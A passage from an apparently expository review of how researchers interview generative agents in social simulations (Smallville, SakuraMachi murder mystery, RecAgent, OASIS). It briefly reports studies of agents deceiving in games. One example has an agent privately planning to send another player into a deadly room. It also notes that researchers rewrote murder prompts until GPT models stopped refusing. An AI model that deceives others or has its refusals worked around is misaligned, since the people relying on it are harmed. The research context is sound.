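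The record check can only lower the count, because it removes false claims to knowledge but doesn't add agents who failed to retrieve a memory they had. The published figures are therefore probably minimums. Park and colleagues could also have searched the other agents' memory streams for the news, but they don't report doing so.

Choi and colleagues paused their simulation at 4:55 pm on 14 February, five minutes before the party was due to start, and read through the agents' memories to count how many had been told about it. They counted 12 or 13, which is close to Stanford's figure. This suggests that Stanford's question about the party didn't miss many agents, although the two towns ran on different models.

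Inspecting memories measures something slightly different from asking questions, because an agent can have an invitation in memory and never retrieve it. That agent has received the news but is unlikely to pass it on or act on it. Neither study counted both the agents that held the memory and the agents that reported it when asked in the same run, which would be the best design because the difference would show how often retrieval fails.

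Choi and colleagues also criticise the original interview software, which retrieved a limited set of memories and gave the model a summary of them along with the question. They report that this process often left out critical information and produced inaccurate answers, so they gave the model up to 1,000 relevant memories directly instead. They say this substantially improved accuracy, but they give no figures. If they are right, the interview method could have caused some of Stanford's "no" answers. However, an agent given 1,000 memories may also recall things that would never have come up in an ordinary conversation with a neighbour.

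### Counting acquaintances

To measure relationships, Park and colleagues asked each agent "Do you know of [name]?" about every other agent, once before the run and once after it. Each round had 600 answers, because 25 agents each answered about 24 others. (The researchers don't say whether the software stored the opening questions.) Two agents counted as acquainted only if each knew of the other. The researchers treated these mutual ties as a network and calculated its density, which is the proportion of possible ties that exist:

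$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of agents and $|E|$ the number of ties. With 25 agents there are $25 \times 24 / 2 = 300$ possible pairs. The density rose from 0.167 (50 ties) at the start to 0.74 (about 222 ties) at the end. On average, an agent went from knowing four others to knowing almost 18.

The researchers checked the "yes" answers against the memory streams here too, and found that 6 of 453 (1.3%) were hallucinated. They don't explain which answers the 453 are. The final network of 222 ties requires 444 "yes" answers, so 453 is probably the number of "yes" answers in the second round.

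If so, the other 147 answers in that round were "no", and 1.3% understates the error, because an agent can only invent an acquaintance with someone it doesn't know. There were at most 153 such cases (the 147 "no" answers and the six inventions), so agents invented an acquaintance in at least 4% of them. That is still a low rate, and the six false answers could have added at most six ties.

The same reading helps with the "no" answers. In only about nine pairs did one agent answer "yes" and the other "no". There would be many more such pairs if agents often failed to recall people who remembered them. The final density is therefore probably not a large underestimate, unless many pairs of agents both failed to recall each other.

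The starting density is less certain. Choi and colleagues publish a table of which agents already knew each other on the morning of 13 February. It marks 94 mutual pairs, a density of 0.31. Their character descriptions may have differed from Stanford's, and researchers evidently disagree on who knew whom. The table marks Tom Moreno and Yuriko Yamamoto as acquainted, for example, while Yu and colleagues describe them as strangers. But if the opening interview missed ties that were already in the agents' seed memories, the network grew less than the published figures suggest. Ties missed at the end of the run would have the opposite effect.

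The higher figure, 94 pairs, also fits better with how far news of the party spread. It means each agent knows 7.5 others on average. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* reproduces Stanford's count of 13 agents who knew about the party when each agent has six to eight acquaintances, but reaches only about 7 when each has four, the number implied by the opening interview. This is weak evidence, because agents also made new acquaintances during the two days.

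Knowing of someone is a weak measure of a relationship. According to his seed memories, John Lin knows of his neighbours Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz but has never met them. He could truthfully answer "yes" about both, and if they did the same, those ties would count as much as his marriage to Mei. An agent can also learn a name just by being nearby, because the software stores observations such as "Maria Lopez is studying for a Chemistry test while drinking coffee". A record check would then confirm that the agent knows of Maria, even if the two had never spoken.

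Over the two days of the runs without flu news, Choi and colleagues counted about 80 conversations between agents who hadn't known each other at the start, while Stanford's network gained about 172 ties. The numbers aren't strictly comparable because Choi and colleagues had changed the rule for starting conversations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many new acquaintances in Stanford's simulation had only seen or heard of each other.

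Some relationships had more substance. Sam met Latoya Williams in the park, where she told him about her photography project, and when they met again he asked how it was going. Under the yes-or-no question, this relationship counts the same as one between two agents who have only seen each other in the cafe.

Yu and colleagues tried a finer measure. After each conversation, their software updates a short description of the relationship, such as "acquaintances" or "colleagues". They had GPT-4 rate the closeness of each described relationship from 0 to 10, with 0 for strangers, 3 for acquaintances, 5 for co-workers and 10 for married couples. The three members of the Lin family scored 10 with each other, and across several runs, relationships in the town as a whole moved towards acquaintance. These scores distinguish a spouse from an acquaintance, but they are based on descriptions written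 by the model, which could be wrong.

### Twelve invitations and five guests

Of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from others, five came, including Maria Lopez and Klaus, whom she had invited as her date. Knowing about the party was therefore a poor guide to whether an agent would attend.

Park and colleagues interviewed the seven absentees. Three said they missed the party because of conflicting commitments. Rajiv, the painter, said that preparing for a show left him no time to plan anything for Valentine's Day. The other four said they were interested in the party, but on the day they didn't plan to go.

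The four agents who expressed interest may have been sincere, because interviews and daily plans draw on memory differently. Unless the invitation appears in the agent's summary or in the account of its previous day, the model may plan the day without it. But a question about the party makes the software retrieve memories of it, and a polite character who has just been reminded of an invitation is likely to sound interested. The interview may therefore have revealed an interest that had no influence on the plan. Park and colleagues don't test this explanation, but the agents' stored plans would show whether they had ever included the party.

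### What the absentees' reasons establish

Rajiv's answer could be checked in a similar way. He had a conflict if his plan for that evening included work on the show. Otherwise, the model might have come up with the show as a plausible excuse when asked. Park and colleagues don't report such a check or give the wording of the question. Rajiv's reply sounds as if someone had asked him about an upcoming party, in which case he was turning down an invitation rather than explaining an absence.

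Even if Rajiv's show did conflict with the party, it might not be the reason he stayed away. The model writes its answer from memories and a question, without access to the computation that produced the earlier decision. To find out whether the show kept him from the party, the researchers would need to run the simulation again without it.

Choi and colleagues continued the same first day in two ways, with and without an article about swine flu, and afterwards asked the agents whether they had attended the party and why. In the first of their three pairs of runs, eight agents came to the party when there was no flu news. Seven of those eight stayed away when there was, and all seven mentioned health or the flu in their answers. Maria had planned to attend but changed her plans after reading the article. The comparison is good evidence that the article kept these agents away, and their answers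 are consistent with that.

However, the answers are not independent evidence. After the article, the researchers added to the prompt that a few neighbours had seemed unwell lately, and they told the model to consider how the news might affect the agent's social interactions. When Ryan Park later explained that he had skipped the party partly because some neighbours had been unwell, he was repeating a detail from the prompt. The instruction alone probably didn't keep agents at home, since seven attended in a version with an article about diabetes.

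In the second and third pairs of runs, Isabella postponed the party because of the flu. The interviewer still asked whether agents had attended "today" and told those who hadn't to explain why. Choi and colleagues publish 13 answers from these two runs, and only four mention the postponement. Most of the others describe a personal decision to stay away. Maria, for example, said in the second run that she had cancelled her plans out of caution. She may well have done so, but the party had been postponed anyway. The question presupposed that the party had taken place, and most of the agents answered as if it had.

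Choi and colleagues conclude that the agents' reasons matched their actual behaviour. This is true insofar as none of them attended a party, but some of the details are doubtful. In the second run, Latoya said she had spent the evening at a meeting in the local community centre. The attendance list places her at Hobbs Cafe at some point between 5 and 7 pm, and Park and colleagues' description of Smallville doesn't mention a community centre. The software matches each planned activity to a place the agent knows, so her plan may have named a community centre while the game sent her to the cafe. Her answer would then match her plan but not the log of her movements, and whether it passed a check would depend on which record the researcher used.

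## Two simulated murder mysteries: asking agents who did it

Most of the Stanford questions were about either a single fact that one agent could tell another, such as Sam's candidacy, or an opinion with no right answer. A murder mystery has a right answer, because the researchers decide who the killer is before the run, but most of the agents can reach it only by combining what several characters know.

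In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) built such a case for up to nine generative agents in SakuraMachi, a small Japanese town in a 3D game world. They wanted agents cheap and fast enough to talk with human players in real time, and used the mystery to test whether these agents could still share and weigh information. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, from the same model family as Smallville's agents.

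### The planted evidence

Francesco Bianchi, who owns the town's sushi restaurant, stabbed the businessman Ahmed Khan in a hotel room the night before the simulation starts. Ahmed was planning to open a rival sushi restaurant. Kaiya and colleagues wrote these events into the agents' long-term memories, giving each character a different part of the story. The ramen chef, Dmitri Ivanov, saw Francesco leave the hotel with a bloody knife, and his goal is to tell others. The doctor, Ravi Patel, knows that Ahmed died at about 8 pm. The police officer, Lizhi Chen, has the goal of identifying the murderer, but none of his published starting memories mentions Francesco. If Lizhi names Francesco after the run, he almost certainly learned something about Francesco during the run.

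Other memories are misleading. Dmitri's girlfriend Aaliyah left him for Ahmed, so other agents have a reason to distrust his testimony. Aaliyah quarrelled with Ahmed on the morning of his death because he was cheating on her with Yi, the librarian. The postman, Richard, once almost hit Ahmed over a complaint about the mail. Marta, the hotel manager, is a close friend of Francesco and may defend him.

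In a harder version, Dmitri sees Francesco hurry out of the hotel late at night, but sees no knife. The agents could still narrow down the suspects by comparing alibis. According to the published memories, Marta, Richard and the musician Fatima were all in the same bar at 8 pm, and Ravi was treating Aaliyah at his clinic. Apart from the officer, only Yi, Dmitri and Francesco have nobody to vouch for them.

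### How the interview worked

Kaiya and colleagues interviewed agents before and after the simulation. The software first retrieved the 15 memories most relevant to the opening question, and the model summarised them. For the interview, this summary replaced the running summary of recent events that Lyfe agents keep during the simulation. The agent then talked to a conversation partner called "the interviewer", much as it would to a neighbour.

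The opening summary lets the agent gather its evidence, which it may never have done in the town. At the end of one run, for example, Marta's running summary drifted between Richard's fight with Ahmed, Francesco's money troubles and a conversation with the officer. An interview that begins with 15 memories about the murder may produce a clearer verdict than Marta would have given anyone in the town.

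The software also updated the agent's memory and summary after each question, so these were stored probes. The updates could affect behaviour only if the run continues, but they can affect later answers either way, so the order of questions matters. In another scenario, Marta is ill and Aaliyah unknowingly grows the plant that would cure her. The interviewer first asked Aaliyah whether she knew how Marta was doing, then whether she knew how she might help her. The second question implies that Marta needs help, whatever Aaliyah said to the first.

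Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers held every interview three times. They treated consistent answers as evidence of a more resilient belief or preference. For a scenario about school clubs, they say they reset the agent before each repetition. Without a reset, an agent could repeat an answer only because it remembered giving it.

Three matching interviews aren't enough to establish that an agent's answer is stable, though differing answers would show that it isn't. An agent that is equally likely to name Francesco or someone else will still give the same answer in all three interviews a quarter of the time.

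### How often the agents named Francesco

When the story included the bloody knife, the officer identified Francesco as the main suspect more than 60% of the time after 15 minutes of interaction, even with all nine agents present. A random choice among the eight other characters would be right 12.5% of the time. This was a good result for a cheap agent in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent running on a current model would do.

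Kaiya and colleagues report more detail for the harder version, with figures for eight of the agents. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs, and the last three are reconstructed from the averages and spreads they report. The figures fit six runs with three interviews each, and for every agent only one combination of results matches both the average and the spread.

| Agent | Named Francesco before (%) | Named Francesco after (%) | Runs with 3 of 3 answers naming him | Runs with 1 or 2 | Runs with none |
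|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitri (witness) | 100 | 66.7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Aaliyah | 33 | 38.9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lizhi (officer) | 0 | 33.3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Marta | 0 | 33.3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Richard | 0 | 33.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Yi | 0 | 16.7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Fatima | 0 | 11.1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ravi | 0 | 11.1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

On average, the share of answers naming Francesco rose from about 17% before the run to 31% after it. Dmitri, the witness, had the highest share after the run, at 66.7%, but he began at 100%. The conversations made him less certain of what he had seen, or at least less likely to say it. Aaliyah's 38.9% mostly reflects suspicion she already had, perhaps because she knew that Ahmed talked about opening a sushi restaurant and that Francesco owned one.

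If the reconstruction is right, the three interviews agreed in 42 of 48 cases on whether Francesco was the main suspect. Chance alone would not produce this. If each of Lizhi's answers had an independent one-in-three chance of naming Francesco, his three interviews would agree in only a third of the runs, but they agreed in all six. His belief seems to have depended mainly on how the run had gone. His 18 answers are therefore closer to six observations than to 18, and more runs would have been more informative than more interviews. This measure covers only Francesco, so an agent that never named him would count as agreeing even if it accused a different person in each interview.

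The illness scenario shows the opposite pattern. Ravi, the only doctor who can recognise Marta's condition, diagnosed it correctly in four of seven runs but never in all three interviews of the same run, so a single interview could have made any of those four runs look like a success or a failure.

Kaiya and colleagues also ran the murder mystery with individual components of the agents removed. The officer did much worse without either the running summary or the memory system that merges related memories and deletes near-duplicates. When they removed a structure that keeps an agent in one activity, such as talking, until a simple rule ends it, the cost rose and the results did not improve.

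The result for the running summary is hard to interpret because the researchers also dropped the opening summary from those agents' interviews. The officer may have learned less in the town, or he may have known just as much but answered less well. Stanford's ablations avoided this problem because every version answered from memories of the same run. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to interview agents from both kinds of run with and without the opening summary.

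### Where the testimony was lost

An officer who fails to name Francesco may never have heard Dmitri's story, or may have heard it and lost it. Kaiya and colleagues therefore followed the testimony through the whole group and estimated the probability that an agent received it, stored it and retrieved it when interviewed. For an agent to report the testimony, all three steps have to succeed:

$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{store} \mid \text{receive}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{store})$$

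In one hypothetical town, 90% of agents hear the testimony, half of those store it, and 80% of those retrieve it. In another, 40% hear it, all of those store it, and 90% of those retrieve it. In both towns, 36% of agents would report the testimony in an interview, but the first town needs a better way of storing memories, while the second needs more conversations. Kaiya and colleagues found that the testimony had a reasonable chance of being lost at every step, so fixing one step would not have been enough.

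Storage is a separate step here because Lyfe agents, unlike Smallville's, discard information. If the testimony is missing from an agent's memory, the agent may have forgotten it or never heard it, and a researcher can tell which only from the conversation log.

An agent can retrieve the right facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In one run of the harder version, Ravi accused Richard, the postman, suggesting that Ahmed's plan for a rival sushi restaurant gave him a motive. The plan was real, and Ravi had evidently learned of it, but it threatened Francesco's business, not Richard. Richard, in turn, suspected Ravi because Ravi kept asking him what he remembered. Kaiya and colleagues see more nuanced reasoning in such answers, which are more elaborate, but both men accused an innocent person.

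Two studies of murder-mystery games show how to separate learning from reasoning. In *Deciphering Digital Detectives*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) had agents play *jubensha*, a Chinese party game in which each player has a private script. They used 720 factual questions, each with its answer in one character's script. Agents with no memory of the game's conversations correctly answered about 31% of the questions on other characters' scripts, which gives a baseline for answers they hadn't learned from anyone. The figure rose to 40% with memory retrieval, and to 50% when the researchers also made agents give fuller replies and check those replies against their own scripts. The last gain probably came from what other agents told them, since their accuracy on their own scripts stayed at about 77%.

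*Questioning the Unknown* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added a lower and an upper reference point. Some agents answered from their own script without playing, and others answered after reading everyone's script. Those who read every script generally did best, but the model's reasoning ability still limited them. SakuraMachi has a lower reference point, the interviews before the run, but no upper one. If GPT-3.5 couldn't solve the harder case even when given all nine characters' memories, better conversations would not have helped much.

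### Questioning the murderer

Francesco is the only agent missing from the published figures for the harder version. Kaiya and colleagues report that he tried to deflect suspicion during the simulation, but they publish no interview answers from him and don't say whether they questioned him.

Francesco's answers would have been difficult to interpret. His goal is to get away with the murder "unless confronted with undeniable evidence", and his memories include a prepared lie for anyone who asks about the previous night, that he felt unwell and went home early. He could tell the interviewer the same lie. A denial would show how well the model follows the role, but not whether the software had retrieved his memory of the killing, because he could give the alibi with or without that memory. The wording of the question would also matter, because mentioning the knife might count as undeniable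 evidence and trigger a confession.

The wording of Francesco's answer wouldn't give him away either. Dmitri remembers going straight home at about 6 pm because he wasn't feeling well, which is nearly the same story as Francesco's alibi. A researcher who searched Francesco's memory for support could also be misled, because the search would find the alibi, and only a careful reader would notice that it is stored as something to say rather than something that happened.

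Yi and Marta, like Francesco, have something to hide. Yi doesn't want anyone to know that she was still sleeping with Ahmed, and Marta has agreed to keep quiet about a night with Francesco. When Marta names a suspect other than Francesco, she may be protecting her friend, or she may never have heard the evidence against him.

One of Francesco's memories is that he murdered Ahmed, so a model that read his memories without playing him would immediately name him as the killer. A study of deception needs to measure the difference between that answer and the one Francesco gives in character.

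In *Jubensha*, Wu and colleagues' agents, using the full system, correctly answered 51% of questions about the murderer's script and 50% of those about other civilians' scripts. The murderer's motive to hide things evidently didn't keep much information from the other agents overall. But many facts in a murderer's script are harmless, so a few successful lies about the crime might not show up in these averages. A murderer's vote is also a poor measure of belief, because murderers in Zhu and colleagues' games always vote for someone else.

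Later researchers have compared what agents say in public with what they say in private. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), agents discuss a claim while an adversary tries to mislead them. After each round, every honest agent answers a question in a separate call to the model that the other agents never see, and a judge labels the private answer and the public statements separately. The adversary gets no private question, so this design measures whether honest agents hide their doubts, but not what the adversary believes.

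*Four Bridges* (2026) records the private thoughts of an agent with something to hide. In the paper's game, one of four agents knows which of four rooms is deadly. In one run, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote privately that whoever took the east room would die, then proposed a "simple plan" that sent another player there. The private text makes the intention clear, but the model wrote it while playing a part. *Four Bridges* prints such thoughts as illustrations and does not use them to classify runs as deceptive.

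A scorer who looks only for false statements would also miss a lot of deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analysed 1,100 simulated games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection, and found that deceptive speech was mostly equivocation. If Francesco replied that it had been a difficult night for everyone, no record could prove him wrong. A useful scoring scheme would therefore need a category for evasive answers.

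### Asking agents whether they succeeded

For *Metacognition is all you need?* (2024), Toy, Tabor and MacAdam built another murder mystery in ReplicantLife, a simulation framework based partly on Stanford's design. One agent's task is to kill as many others as possible, another is a detective, and the rest are bystanders. At the end of a run, the software can put questions to all agents or particular ones. The published examples are "Who do you suspect is the murderer?", "What did you learn recently?" and "Did you accomplish your goal?"

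The question about the murderer has a right answer, as in SakuraMachi. To answer the question about the goal, the agent has to grade itself, which ReplicantLife's agents already do throughout the run. Each one periodically reviews its progress, gives itself a numerical score with a reason, and stores both in memory. If the score is too low, the agent looks for a better strategy. Toy and colleagues call this process metacognition and were testing whether it improves performance.

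The stored scores make the final answer less informative. The software retrieves memories that are similar to the question, and a note about progress towards a goal is very similar to "Did you accomplish your goal?" An agent that overrated itself halfway through could therefore retrieve that judgement at the end and repeat it, which would look like confirmation but add no new evidence. In the framework's zombie scenario, agents start without a goal and may develop one as they go, so an agent could report success at something it had only recently decided to do.

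Toy and colleagues scored the simulations on five criteria: believability, learning, achievement of individual goals, higher-level thinking and the overall outcome, such as how many agents survived the zombies. To save money, they had a language model help with the judging. They cite earlier work in which a model judge agreed with people 80% of the time. They write that the model did as well as a human in their own spot checks, but give no figures. They also don't describe separately checking the interview answers against the simulation log, which the judge would need to tell whether an agent's claim of success is true.

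The researchers report that agents with metacognition outperformed the other versions by "33", presumably per cent. This is weak evidence because it comes from three runs per version, mostly on Mistral 7B, a small model even in 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected the murder scenario's prompts about killing until the researchers heavily rewrote them. An evasive interview answer from a murderer running on such a model could therefore come from the model's safety training rather than the character's wish to escape.

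The agents' claims would be easy to check because the software already holds the facts. A researcher could compare the detective's suspect with the role assigned at the start, and the murderer's claim of success with the number of agents still alive. Finding out when the detective began to suspect the right person would require questions during the run. On the project's code page, replicantlife, "pause and ask a question" appears only in a list of development notes. Users can already insert a thought into a running agent's memory, but the software gives it the maximum importance score of 10, so it works like the "inner voice" in Smallville and would be a poor measurement tool.

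## Tracking change: questions after every conversation and interviews in two branches

An interview at the end of a run can show that a detective suspects the right person, but not which conversation led to the suspicion. Two early designs track change more closely. In one, researchers check what every agent knows after each conversation. In the other, they split a running simulation into two branches, change one agent's profile in one of them, and interview that agent in both.

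### A knowledge check after every chat

The first design comes from a Czech group that also works with simpler models of how diseases and news spread. Kadlecová, Vidnerová and Neruda (2024) describe two of these models in a talk, *Modelling Pitfalls and What Can We Get from LLMs*. In a network version of the SIR (susceptible, infectious, recovered) model, a person who meets an infected contact catches the disease with a fixed probability. In a tipping model, a person changes once the share of neighbours who have changed passes a threshold. Everyone in these models is in exactly one state at a time, so you can plot the spread by counting the people in each state. A generative agent has a list of sentences instead of a state, so someone has to decide whether the list shows that the agent knows the news.

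Vidnerová, Kadlecová and colleagues (2024), in *Information Spread Modelling Using Generative Agents*, left that decision to a language model. They took Isabella, Maria and Klaus from Smallville and placed them in a small network, where linked agents can meet and chat. They generated all the text with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model they ran on their own hardware. Two agents who meet take turns until one says goodbye or the chat reaches a limit (six replies in the first experiment). The model then summarises the exchange as a fact, which the software saves. Each agent has a general memory and a separate memory for each acquaintance.

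After every chat, the researchers gave the model a description of each agent and a list of its memories, and asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether the agent knew a particular fact. *Modelling Information Spread using Generative Agents* (2024), the team's conference poster, gives the fact as "Isabella organises a party", which only Isabella knew at the start.

| Experiment | Agents | Meetings in one round | Questions in one round |
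|---|---|---|---|
| I | Isabella, Maria, Klaus | Isabella and Maria, then Maria and Klaus | 6 |
| II | The same, plus Julia, a sociable florist who loves partying | Maria and Isabella, then Maria with Klaus and Julia in random order | 12 |
| III | The same four | Maria and Isabella, then the three other links in random order | 16 |

The last column is the number of chats times the number of agents. Vidnerová and colleagues plotted the spread for each experiment, but they call the experiments preliminary and wanted only to learn whether news passes between the agents and whether they could measure it.

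Tracking what an agent knows over time can distinguish explanations that a final interview can't. Suppose an agent who knows about the party has a 50% chance of passing on the news in each chat with an agent who doesn't. In the first experiment, Klaus can hear it only from Maria, so the chance that he knows is 25% after one round, 50% after two and 69% after three. If agents always passed the news on, he would know after the first round. After 20 rounds, he would almost certainly say he knew in either case. News also differs from disease in how many conversations it takes to spread. Kadlecová and colleagues point out that hearing something once is usually not enough, and that the effect of hearing it again depends on what came before.

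Estimating that number takes many runs, though, because a curve for three agents has only two steps. Comparing the three experiments is also risky, because the second adds both a party-loving agent and a new link, and a difference in spread could come from either. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* found that the network alone can matter a great deal in Smallville. To test whether Julia's love of parties matters, the researchers would have to keep the network fixed and change only her description.

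### Asking about Klaus instead of asking Klaus

The question goes to a model outside the role-play, so the character can't feign interest out of politeness or hide a secret. The check also doesn't need to add anything to the agent's memory, so it can be read-only.

The drawback is that the check skips the agent's own retrieval. Kaiya and colleagues traced three steps at SakuraMachi (receiving, storing and retrieving), and having a model read the whole list of memories tests only the first two. Rajiv Patel would count as informed even though he failed to recall Sam's candidacy.

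This matters in the Czech design because when Klaus talks to Julia, the model receives his general memory and his memory of Julia, but not his memory of Maria. If the software files Maria's news only under Maria, the check will count Klaus as informed even though he can't tell Julia. Vidnerová and colleagues don't explain which memory a summary goes into. Asking Klaus the same question in character would settle it. A "yes" from the outside model and a "no" from Klaus would point to a retrieval problem, while the reverse would suggest that Klaus had guessed or made something up.

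Researchers can also track change without asking the agents questions. In *AgentLens* (2024), a tool for inspecting such simulations, a user searches the agents' memories for the word "party" and traces the invitation from Isabella to a second agent and then to others. In this example, the news spread faster as more agents passed it on. A keyword search takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. But it would miss a memory of "Isabella's Valentine's celebration", and would wrongly match "loves partying" in Julia's description if the search covered that too.

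A single yes or no also doesn't show how much of the news an agent has received. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) follows news articles through networks of models and has an outside model, the "auditor", write several targeted questions about each article. The auditor then marks whether each piece of information is still present. For Isabella's party, separate questions about the host, the place and the time would distinguish an agent who knows enough to attend from one who has only heard that there is a party.

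### When the answer is "possible"

Mixtral tended not to answer in one word. The researchers added an example of the format they wanted, with YES and NO between asterisks, and still got answers such as "POSSIBLE".

That answer can be reasonable. If Klaus remembers only that Maria mentioned an evening at the cafe, it is debatable whether he knows that Isabella is organising a party. Forcing the model to choose yes or no would only hide the doubt. But with three agents, counting one "possible" as a yes instead of a no moves the curve by a third of its height, so it is safer to plot both versions.

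The same group had already used probabilities for a different purpose. Kadlecová and colleagues had a model predict how Germans with given opinions would vote, and let it list several parties with a probability for each. An agent's answer of "yes, 0.6" would be more informative than "possible", but the researchers would still have to check whether agents who gave that answer had heard the news about 60% of the time.

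Frequent questions also give small errors more chances to accumulate. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time, independently at each check. After 20 checks, about a third of the agents who had never heard of the party would have answered "yes" at least once. A researcher who dates an agent's knowledge from its first "yes" would wrongly record that these agents had heard about it. Requiring two "yes" answers in a row would remove most of these errors.

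Vidnerová and colleagues could estimate this noise from data they already have. Each chat changes the memories of only two agents, but the check covers all of them. For the agents who didn't take part, the prompt is the same as last time, so any change in the answer is noise. In the experiments with four agents, that applies to half of the answers after each chat. The researchers list noisy replies and the lack of a benchmark among the drawbacks of their approach, and plan to tune the questions. For a fact this simple, a person could also read the transcripts and mark when the party came up. That would give a benchmark for the check, though not for how realistic the spread is.

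### A score after every round

Asking for a number also avoids forcing a yes or no. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *When Large Language Model based Agent Meets User Behavior Analysis*, which introduced RecAgent, a simulation of people who use a film recommendation site. In each round, an agent can visit the site, chat with friends, post to them or do nothing. To study conformity, the researchers had five well-connected agents watch a film and share their opinions. After every round, they asked each agent to score the film from 1 to 10. The scores were spread fairly evenly between 3 and 8 at first, but were concentrated at 6 and 7 by the end.

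Wang and colleagues also measured how often agents with $i$ friends changed their score over ten rounds:

$$AC(i) = \frac{1}{10\,|U_i|} \sum_{u \in U_i} \sum_{r=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\left(s_{u,r-1} \neq s_{u,r}\right)$$

Here $U_i$ is the set of agents with $i$ friends, and $s_{u,r}$ is agent $u$'s score after round $r$. The last term equals 1 if the score changed and 0 if it didn't. The scores of agents with more friends tended to change more often, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of social influence.

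The formula ignores the size and direction of a change. An agent that wavers between 6 and 7 every round gets the maximum of 1, while an agent whose friends persuade it to move from 3 to 8 once gets 0.1. Some wavering would probably occur by chance even without friends. The drift towards 6 and 7 could also partly reflect the scores the model tends to give. Running the same ten rounds with chats and posts switched off would show how much of the wavering and the drift depends on other agents.

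### The same agent in two branches

RecAgent's other design tests cause and effect more directly. Wang and colleagues ran the simulation for five rounds and then split it into two branches. They changed an agent's profile in one branch but not the other, then ran both for five more rounds. They compared the agent's chats in the two branches and interviewed it in each, asking it to recommend a film to others and explain why. They did this for two agents.

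| Agent | Branch | Interests in the profile | Film recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Smith | Original | Sci-fi, thriller, suspense | *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* |
| David Smith | Altered | Family-friendly, romantic, comedy | *Miracle on 34th Street* |
| Michael Jones | Original | Romantic | *Titanic* |
| Michael Jones | Altered | Sci-fi, thriller, action | *Inception* |

The chats changed in the same direction. The original David talked about how mind-blowing *Inception* was, while the altered David asked a friend for something heartwarming. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recommendations changed "exactly because of the preference differences".

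The agents' reasons add little support for this. Three of the four are in the third person, such as the explanation that Michael, "being a compassionate and meticulous individual", would appreciate *Titanic*. They read like an outside model's account of a profile, although the researchers were supposedly interviewing the agent. None of the four mentions a particular conversation or a film that the agent watched during the simulation, so a model that had seen only the profile could have written them all. Interviewing an agent with the altered profile before the first round would test this. If it also recommended *Miracle on 34th Street*, the interviews would show that the model follows a profile, but not whether the ten rounds had any effect.

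The reasons can also fit more than one result. The original David describes *Eternal Sunshine* as a sci-fi romance, and the altered David's interests include romantic films, so the same recommendation could have passed as a success in the other branch too. Deciding in advance which genres count for which profile would prevent this.

The difference between the branches is better evidence. Both branches share the first five rounds, so nothing before the split can explain why they differ. After the split, however, the model's wording, the actions agents choose and the films the site recommends vary by chance in each branch independently. Two branches with identical profiles would therefore also differ, and running each branch once can't show by how much.

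The remedy is to continue each branch several times from the same saved state. If the change had no effect, every way of dividing the results between "original" and "altered" would be equally likely. With $n$ continuations of each branch, the chance that all the altered ones come out on the expected side of all the original ones is

$$p = \frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

This is 1/2 with one continuation of each branch, 1/20 with three of each and 1/70 with four. As with the repeated interviews at SakuraMachi, we have to count continuations, not answers.

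This standard is rather too strict for RecAgent's two agents. The researchers replaced one taste in films with another in the model's input text, and both agents then recommended a film that matched the new taste. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that. But the same design would look just as convincing for a subtler change, such as one new friend, where ordinary variation could easily produce the whole difference.

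Even a well-replicated comparison would show only that the profile change as a whole had an effect. Along with his tastes, David's personality changed from adventurous, energetic, ambitious and optimistic to introverted, cautious and quick-tempered, and Michael's personality changed as well. The effect after five rounds also includes whatever David's friends said in response to his changed behavior. An interview straight after the split would isolate the immediate effect of the profile, and comparing it with the later one would show what the conversations in between added.

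### What frequent questions cost

Extra branches were affordable even in 2023. Wang and colleagues report that ten agents running on ChatGPT cost about $0.25 a round. Running four continuations of each of the two branches, at five rounds each, would take 40 rounds and cost about $10. Time was a bigger obstacle. A round took about 220 seconds with ten agents and 1.9 hours with 100, when all of them acted and the software used a single access key for the model. Vidnerová and colleagues also say their approach doesn't scale to large communities.

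The number of questions grows faster than the number of branches. Asking each of 25 agents 10 questions every hour for two simulated days produces 25 × 10 × 48 = 12,000 answers, compared with 600 in each round of Stanford's survey of acquaintances. If each prompt contains 2,000 tokens of memories and instructions, the model must process 24 million tokens for the interviews alone. Putting all 10 questions in one prompt reduces the number of calls to 1,200, but an earlier question can then reveal the answer to a later one.

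For questions about an agent, most of this work is unnecessary. Smallville's memory stream keeps the creation time of every entry, so a researcher can wait until the run is over, rebuild the stream as it stood at any hour and question an outside model about it. The researcher can also find the hour when an agent learned of the party with at most six questions instead of 48, by starting in the middle of the run and repeatedly halving the remaining interval. For ten facts and 25 agents, that means at most 1,500 answers instead of 12,000. This search works only if agents remember what they have learned, and a single wrong answer can send it to the wrong half. RecAgent's agents forget and merge memories, so there the researcher would need copies saved during the run.

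Asking an agent questions in character requires saved copies in Smallville too. Which memories the agent retrieves depends on when it last used each one, and the memory stream stores only the most recent time. By the end of the run, the software has overwritten the times that would have determined what Klaus could recall at noon on the first day.

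## Interview functions built into OASIS and AgentSociety

In most of the studies so far, the researchers wrote their own interview software, so they decided which memories the model would receive and whether to save the exchange. Two larger simulators, OASIS and AgentSociety, come with functions for questioning agents during a run. These make interviews much easier, but researchers can now leave such choices to a default setting without considering them.

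### How an OASIS interview runs

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulator of social media sites such as X and Reddit that can hold up to a million agents. In each time step, which represents three minutes, the software activates some of the agents, a recommendation system picks posts for them, and the language model chooses each agent's action, such as liking a post or following someone. The original 21 actions did not include an interview. It was added on 2 June 2025, according to the list of updates on the open-source project's code page, CAMEL-AI's *OASIS*.

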